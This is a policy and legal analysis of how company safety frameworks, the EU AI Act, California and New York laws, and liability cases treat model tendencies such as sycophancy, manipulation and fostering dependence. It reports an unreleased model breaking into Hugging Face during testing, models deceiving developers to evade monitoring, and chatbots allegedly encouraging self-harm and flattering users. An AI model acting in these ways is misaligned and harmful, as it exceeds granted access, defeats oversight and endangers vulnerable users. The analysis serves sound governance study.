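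The rule for updates has a similar gap. After the first release, Google repeats the full assessment only if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the gain could undermine the earlier case for safety. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused harm by changing the model's personality. Under a rule like Google's, such a change would not trigger a new assessment unless the model had also become more capable.

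### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI used to have a release threshold for persuasion. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it rated each model's ability in four areas, including persuasion, and could release a model only if every rating was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. GPT-4o was rated medium for persuasion in 2024, which met the threshold.

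The second version, introduced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), has no such threshold. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and planned to handle it through its Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

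Emotional reliance would also fit the same criteria poorly. A developer could argue that it isn't instantaneous, irremediable or new, because it builds up over months, many people recover from it, and chatbots were already causing it. It would also be hard to classify as severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deliberately sets a high threshold for severe harm, requiring the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI adds that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

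The change drew criticism at once. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with", because OpenAI had not even kept it as a subject for research. He also rejected the broader approach of defending only against dangers one can describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

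Nine days after the announcement, OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The old threshold would probably not have flagged that model, because it measured how well a model could persuade, and the complaint about the update was that it flattered people. The threshold would have flagged the model only if the update had also made GPT-4o much more persuasive, which nobody has reported.

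Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad overall to see an update but objected that the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune. Fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies while leaving its abilities much the same, as the experiments with insecure code showed. A developer that skips tests after fine-tuning will miss some of those changes.

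The second version has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and must have them during development if the capability is Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release in response to this finding, but did not ban the release.

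### Alignment evidence as a condition for training

OpenAI has recently given propensity more weight after an accident. During a test in the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, so it was not monitoring the model for bad behaviour.

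OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment. Automated monitors now check the internal activity of its most capable models during training and testing with tools, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor.

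This is a real use of propensity as a trigger, although it stopped training rather than a release. OpenAI lists deception, reward hacking and unauthorised access, which become more dangerous as a model gets better at hacking. It does not list dependence. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment testing and close monitoring as part of deploying a model inside the company, before customers have it.

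### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had the plainest release rule of the three companies. According to GovAI, it defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Later versions left out persuasion because Anthropic thought persuasion was not yet understood well enough for a commitment.

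In February, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports that outside experts may review. Anthropic says that since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, has been able to request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

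A company can assess propensity more easily in a written report than with a threshold, because it doesn't have to reduce the evidence to one number. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging its developers was very low, partly because the model did not seem to have consistent dangerous goals and partly because it lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. But a company that writes its argument after seeing the results can give each piece of evidence whatever weight it likes. A limit fixed in advance would help with this more than external review does.

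| Company | Version | Manipulation or persuasion | Where propensity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.1 (April 2026) | Exploratory capability level | Choosing risks to study; judging models capable of stealth or of accelerating AI research |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025); revision announced August 2026 | Outside the framework since 2025 | Alignment evidence required during training, since August 2026 |
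| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Left out of earlier versions as too little understood | Arguments about sabotage |

### The EU Code from evidence to decision

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a sequence of steps for signatories that ends in a decision on whether to proceed.

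The signatory first lists the risks its model might pose. The list must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also look for other risks among five broad types, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. The Code gives examples to draw on, including risks to public mental health.

The signatory considers the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances to identify possible sources of risk. Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists ten propensities, including a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, such as by manipulating or deceiving, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. The list omits sycophancy and fostering dependence, but it gives only examples.

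Signatories must next run state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" under Measure 3.2. The "and/or" gives a developer some room to argue that capability tests are enough for a given risk. But the methods must suit the risk, and testers must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The developer must also describe the model's propensities in its report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. It would be hard to describe them without testing them.

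The Code's drafting is less careful about how to test propensities. The Code defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects to measure their full range. Enhancing a model this way works for measuring a capability, but it distorts a propensity. However, the Code also requires test conditions to match the model's expected use, which is the better standard for propensities.

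The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It can give these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate", so it doesn't have to forecast a rate.

Measure 4.1 covers how signatories use the estimate to make a decision, and it gives propensity a smaller role. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities", risk estimates or other measures. A signatory can therefore leave propensity out of its tiers, even after testing for it.

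Adding propensity to a tier can also make the rule looser or stricter. Suppose a model reaches the top manipulation tier if it changes the minds of at least 60% of people in a trial. A developer could loosen the rule by also requiring that the model manipulate people without instructions in at least 1% of its replies, so that fewer models reach the tier. Or the developer could tighten the rule by lowering the bar to 40% for models that manipulate people that often, so that more models reach the tier. The Code permits both designs, but only the second makes a tendency to manipulate count against a model that would otherwise pass.

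If a risk is not on the compulsory list and tiers do not suit it, the signatory may instead use other criteria, which need not refer to capability.

Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be, the signatory must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. This rule is stronger than any in the three companies' current frameworks, but letting each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk weakens it considerably.

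### How OpenAI and Google apply the Code to manipulation

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for these laws in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the separate Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach, and the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Loss-of-control risk depends heavily on what a model tends to do, but the tiers for it mostly describe abilities, such as being able to evade monitoring reliably.

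OpenAI describes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that safeguards such as monitoring after release often suit these risks better than tests beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because the harm depends on who is using the model and how many accounts they run, which a test before release can't reveal. The argument is much weaker for a model that manipulates its own users, since a developer can look for that in replayed conversations before release.

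OpenAI's position is also hard to reconcile with the Code. Manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, so a signatory must define measurable tiers for it and cannot use other criteria instead. OpenAI describes this document as a public summary of the framework it uses for the Code, and the AI Office receives the full version, which may contain more. Google's exploratory level fits the requirement better because it at least describes an ability that a model might or might not have.

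### Three uses of "foreseeable" in the EU rules

The AI Act first uses foreseeability to define systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk merely because it hasn't caused harm yet. At this stage, it is enough that the kind of harm is foreseeable, and published research will often show that it is.

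Measure 4.2 requires more, because the developer must consider future risk as well as the risk the model poses now. If a company plans to add voice and long-term memory to its chatbot next month, and expects either feature to push the risk over its limit, it should act before launching them. In its report to the AI Office, the company must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold.

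An exemption for updates also refers to propensities. A signatory can skip some of the work, such as bringing in external testers, if a new model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. The new model must score no higher on capability tests, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that do not raise the risk. It must also have no known difference in propensities that could reasonably be foreseen to raise the risk materially. A developer that knows its newly added reward for thumbs-up ratings has made the model more manipulative could not use this exemption. Google's framework has no equivalent condition for updates.

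### A chatbot that fosters dependence

Suppose a signatory to the Code has trained a general model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The model is no more persuasive than its competitors, but a trial suggests that 2% of its users will become dependent on it, which would be 2 million people if it had 100 million users in Europe. Whether the Code requires the developer to withhold the model depends on how one interprets two definitions.

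The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition includes significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. On a narrow reading, the chatbot falls outside it, because nobody is targeting anyone and the model's persuasive ability is ordinary.

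On a broad reading, 100 million people count as a large population. The definition also mentions long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which describes slow attachment to a chatbot quite well. The main obstacle to applying the definition is the word "strategic". A regulator could more easily call the influence strategic if the developer had trained the model to bring people back every day, since the influence would then serve a purpose.

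If dependence is not manipulation, it may still be a risk to public mental health. But a risk on the Code's list of examples must also meet the legal definition of a systemic risk, which requires it to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, a harm that weaker models also cause does not qualify. Attachment seems to be such a harm, since even the fairly small model in Kirk and colleagues' trial produced it. The experts who led the drafting seem to favour this reading. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they urge the Commission to apply these duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

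The broad reading also has support. The same experts included public mental health among the examples, which would be odd if harm of this sort could never qualify. The Code also counts growth with the number of users as a contributing sign that a risk is systemic, and signatories agree to read the list in good faith, considering how probable and severe a harm is. And a leading model might foster more dependence than a weaker one because it remembers more, sounds more human and gives better advice.

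For this chatbot, the narrow reading fits the words better. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A contributing sign cannot replace that essential requirement, and reading the list in good faith does not remove it. The broad reading becomes convincing if the developer's own tests show that dependence increases as its models improve, but there is little evidence of that so far. An engaging voice kept people talking to ChatGPT for longer, but in Kirk's trial, access to earlier conversations made no measurable difference to people's wellbeing.

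Suppose the broad reading prevails. Because public mental health is not on the compulsory list, the developer may set a limit on behaviour alone, such as 15 replies per 100,000 that encourage emotional reliance. The Code also requires a safety margin that takes into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. OpenAI's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. With a forecast of 10.6, as for GPT-5.4, even the smallest margin in that range gives

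10.6 × 2 = 21.2

which is over the limit, so the developer would have to improve the model first. Without the margin, the model would pass, and its real rate, which was 32.1 for GPT-5.4, would turn out to be more than twice the limit.

The Code therefore allows a release trigger based on propensity alone, but only for risks outside the compulsory list. A developer need not choose 15 rather than 50, but it must justify its choice to the AI Office. The Code would normally not apply if the same chatbot ran on a model below the compute threshold, as a small companion app might.

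### The ban on manipulative systems

The AI Act contains another rule with no capability threshold. Article 5 prohibits placing on the market, or using, an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and thereby causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

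The ban applies to systems such as chatbots, whatever the size of the model behind them. A separate part of the Article covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't list loneliness, although many lonely people would be covered because of their age or a disability.

It is unclear from the word "purposefully" whether a tendency that emerged in training can count. According to the preamble to the Act, the provider need not have intended the harm. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, for example by exploiting human feedback, without the provider wanting this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced a similar result using simulated thumbs-up ratings.

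Unforeseeability is a partial defence here. According to the preamble, one may not presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system and beyond the provider's control, which the provider could not reasonably foresee and so could not mitigate. A developer whose replay had flagged guilt-tripping before release would struggle to use this defence.

Whether the ban covers the chatbot in the example depends on how it keeps its users. If it makes them feel guilty whenever they try to leave, and some stay up all night or give up their friends as a result, a regulator could argue that every part of the ban applies. If it is just kind, patient and always available, there may be no manipulative technique to prohibit, even if as many people become dependent. The ban also requires proof about harm, which developers seldom have before a release, so it will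 be easier to enforce against a product already in use.

### Catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

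The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
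- evade the control of its developer or user

"Foreseeable" narrows the duty here, since a developer need not plan for dangers that nobody could have expected. It does not make foreseeable misbehaviour a reason to stop a release. The chatbot that fosters dependence would fall outside the definition even if it contributed to hundreds of deaths, because the deaths would happen one at a time over many months, and because encouraging dependence is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

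Under SB 53, a developer must inform the state within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count, and the law leaves the developer to decide what a failed test means for a release.

New York came closer to a direct release rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer would have been responsible only if that person's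 conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the developer's own activities and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition on release and added a definition of catastrophic risk like SB 53's, with the same "foreseeable and material" wording. New York kept some stricter rules, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

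SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the details have legal weight. If OpenAI put a limit on emotional reliance into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, California could arguably penalise it for releasing a model that exceeded the limit. This makes a promise more credible, but it also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep such limits out of the framework. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality, but the framework's risk categories do not cover such problems.

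### What authorities can enforce in late 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, impose fines, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Following the Code of Practice remains voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it came out. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

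| Rule | Applies from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulative systems | February 2025 (fines from August 2025) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, duties for general models | August 2025 (fines from August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
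| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Large companies face much higher maximum fines in Europe than in California. A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $3.5 billion in Europe for a manipulative system and up to $1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

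## Foreseeable harm in liability law

Only public authorities can enforce most of the rules in frontier AI laws, but an injured user, or the family of a user who has died, can sue the developer. A lawsuit comes too late to stop the release that did the harm, but it can influence the next one, because a developer that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to hold back a model likely to cause it. The plaintiff usually has to prove much less about what the developer could foresee than OpenAI tries to predict about a model's behaviour from replayed conversations.

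### What negligence law means by foreseeable

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury. Florida's Supreme Court explained how foreseeability affects duty and causation in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which a man's digging machine struck an electric cable where the power company had marked the ground as safe. Under that ruling, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others has a duty to take care, and a judge decides whether the activity creates such a risk. The jury normally decides causation, considering whether the plaintiff's own injury was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did.

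A defendant can be liable even if the exact course of events was unforeseeable. In a British case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

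For a family suing over a chatbot, it may therefore be enough to show that research had already linked similar chatbots to similar harm. The family doesn't have to show that the developer could have known how often the model would encourage emotional reliance.

How broadly a court describes the harm can determine whether it was foreseeable, and so decide the case. It is foreseeable that any chatbot may upset some of its users. But most people in 2022 would have found it far-fetched that a chatbot playing a television character would lead a 14-year-old to take his own life. Courts choose a description somewhere between these two.

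Likelihood matters more when the court considers whether the defendant was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $5 million a year and prevent two deaths, each of which a court values at $10 million. The expected loss is $20 million, so leaving out the safeguard is careless. If it would prevent only 0.4 deaths a year, the expected loss is $4 million, and leaving it out is reasonable. An error of the size common in OpenAI's forecasts could therefore reverse the answer. Juries rarely do this sum, but it shows why a developer's estimates still matter after a court has found a duty.

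### Defective designs and missing warnings

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Foreseeability still matters because it is part of the definition of a design defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, considers a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unsafe.

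For a chatbot, the alternative design might be a version that stops role-playing when a user mentions suicide, or simply an earlier model. Plaintiffs in car cases often have to pay engineers to design a safer part, whereas AI developers keep earlier versions and can sometimes restore one within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The plaintiff must still show that the alternative would have prevented the injury, which is harder than identifying one.

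California, where families have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would be difficult if it never measured those risks.

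A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk. In California, strict liability for failure to warn covers risks that the company knew of or could have known of from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o discussed emotional reliance, but few users read system cards. In court, such a document might be better evidence that the company knew of the risk than that it warned users.

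### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied these rules to Character.AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023. According to the complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he wrote that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character, and he became increasingly withdrawn. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

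The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and considers whether they would justify a lawsuit. The ruling therefore contains no findings about what happened to Sewell or why.

The defendants answered the negligence claim by arguing that they owed Garcia's son no duty. In Florida, people ordinarily have no legal duty to prevent someone's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. The judge noted that Garcia had cited no authority for her argument that the company's control over the app created a similar duty.

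The judge found a duty on a different basis, the test from *McCain*. Under that test, defendants owe a duty if their conduct "foreseeably created a broader 'zone of risk'" that threatened others and they could control that risk. The complaint made many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers. In 2021, for example, Google had cited its safety and fairness policies in refusing the founders' request to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot they had worked on there. Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into such a system's words. The judge concluded that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

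These warnings concerned an earlier system and a general danger. Nobody had to show that the company had measured, or could have measured, how often its characters declared love to teenagers. According to the blog AI Laws, the question was what the defendants knew or should have known about Character.AI, and the court considered allegations about a growing body of research on human-like design.

The defendants also argued that the app was a service and therefore outside product liability. The judge treated it as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. The order answered the product question only for these design claims and on facts not yet proved, although some later commentary, including Mondaq's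 *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, says the question remained open.

It is unclear whether a propensity counts as design or expression. A flattering reply consists of words, but the model's tendency to flatter comes from the rewards its developer chose. The characters' human mannerisms are also a tendency in how they talk, and the judge listed them with the design choices. A plaintiff could argue that a reward for thumbs-up ratings is the same kind of design choice. A developer would answer that training shapes every word a model produces, so treating training as design would eliminate the exception for expression.

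The distinction also matters for the free-speech defence. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output, which users have a right to receive. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company could cite many precedents in which courts dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for suicides. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

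The judge dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and let the main claims proceed, but they never reached trial. ABC 17 News reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The "zone of risk" reasoning therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like this one will give plaintiffs false hope.

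### What plaintiffs say OpenAI knew

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, so his case concerns earlier versions of the model. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on suicide methods and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

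According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI could have built a safer alternative design with technology it already had.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. These flags concern one user after the model's release, so they bear more directly on how OpenAI should have responded than on whether it should have released the model. A developer that cannot predict which users will be in danger may still have a duty to act when its software identifies one.

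Many other suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a filing that discusses eight of these, five of which involve deaths. The people who died were between 16 and 48, and only two were minors, so the plaintiffs can't rely only on the special vulnerability of children. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline.

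Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was manipulating users and building dependency, and point to whistleblowers as a reason it should have known of the dangers. A deception claim uses foresight differently, because the states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its staff knew, without proving that the company could have predicted any particular injury.

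Earlier statements by insiders may matter in liability cases. For example, former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger's remark about foreseen harm to users is close to what a plaintiff needs to establish a duty of care. It proves much less about whether a given design was defective or caused a given death.

### How OpenAI defends itself

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributed Adam's death partly to misuse, including "unforeseeable use". It said that its terms required parental consent for under-18s and prohibited use for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. But product liability covers misuse that a company can reasonably expect, and a rule against something is some evidence that the company expected it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal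 planning or intent. That estimate came after Adam's death, but OpenAI would find it hard to claim surprise in later cases.

Causation may be a better defence. OpenAI says that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. In cases about toxic substances, some American courts have used population studies to estimate the probability that an exposure caused a person's illness:

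probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people. If a chatbot raised a risk from 10 to 15 in 100,000, RR would be 1.5 and the probability that the chatbot caused a given case would be one-third, which is below the usual standard of "more likely than not". The risk would have to more than double to meet that standard. No trial has shown an increase close to that size for chatbots, and the four-week trial of warmer and colder models found no measurable average effect of warmth on wellbeing.

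However, the formula leaves out evidence about the individual. A cancer patient usually can't show which chemical caused the tumour, but Adam's parents have his conversations. A jury may conclude from them that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, even if the average user is unaffected.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

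In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman, a ChatGPT user, was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is strong if the question is whether OpenAI could have foreseen this attack, but weaker if the question is whether it could have foreseen that some users would seek help with violence, since it tests how its models respond to such requests.

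A developer can also argue that its product reflected the state of the art, meaning that nobody at the time knew of the danger or how to avoid it. This defence is weak for sycophancy, which experiments had demonstrated by 2023. It would be stronger for a company whose model became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code in 2024, before researchers had reported that effect.

In the coordinated cases, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 1 December 2026) describes this as a central question. The group had grown to 33 suits by then. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue negligence.

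| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A companion chatbot caused a 14-year-old's death | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine* and related suits | ChatGPT encouraged or assisted self-harm, or reinforced delusions | 33 suits coordinated in San Francisco; product or service still disputed |
| Murder-suicide in Connecticut | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | Federal judge refused in April to pause or dismiss the case because of a similar state one |
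| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September; a victim's widow opposed it in October |
| Eight state attorneys general | False claims of safety; misuse of children's data | Filed on 14 October |

None of these cases is known to have produced a verdict. The April ruling on the murder-suicide addressed only the overlap between two lawsuits and did not decide fault (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

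### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settled the European dispute over whether software is a product by expressly including it. The preamble mentions AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The preamble still excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so lawyers may argue about design and expression in Europe too.

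A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

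The injury must be one that the Directive recognises: death, physical injury or medically recognised damage to psychological health. The lonely man who stops answering his friends would have no claim for loneliness alone, but he might have one if a doctor diagnosed depression and he could link it to the chatbot.

A company can escape liability by proving that the defect was undiscoverable even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. OpenAI's statement after the GPT-4o withdrawal that it "can't predict every issue" would not be enough, because a test for flattery had existed for years.

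The defence is harder to apply to a fault that a test would probably have missed. OpenAI's replay forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance for GPT-5.4, but the real rate more than doubled. OpenAI could argue that even the best method available would not have revealed the increase. A claimant could reply that a month-long trial might have revealed it, or that the rate already measured in the previous model was enough to reveal the defect.

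The defence also becomes weaker after release. It must cover the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a company that runs and updates its own chatbot keeps that control. If complaints in the first week reveal the fault, the company can't use its earlier ignorance to excuse harm in the second month. Member states may remove the defence, within limits, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the older directive.

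Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. A court can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

### Laws that name the harm in advance

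Some legislatures have made it unnecessary to argue about whether certain harms were foreseeable. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably meets the definition, because people also use it for company.

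An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. In effect, this is a condition for release that applies regardless of the evidence about a particular model. The legislature has decided that this kind of harm is foreseeable for all such chatbots, so a developer can't avoid the duty by showing that its own model has never encouraged self-harm.

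People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A violation may also help in an ordinary negligence case, though a family would still have to prove causation. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if its violation of a law caused the injury and the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that type of harm.

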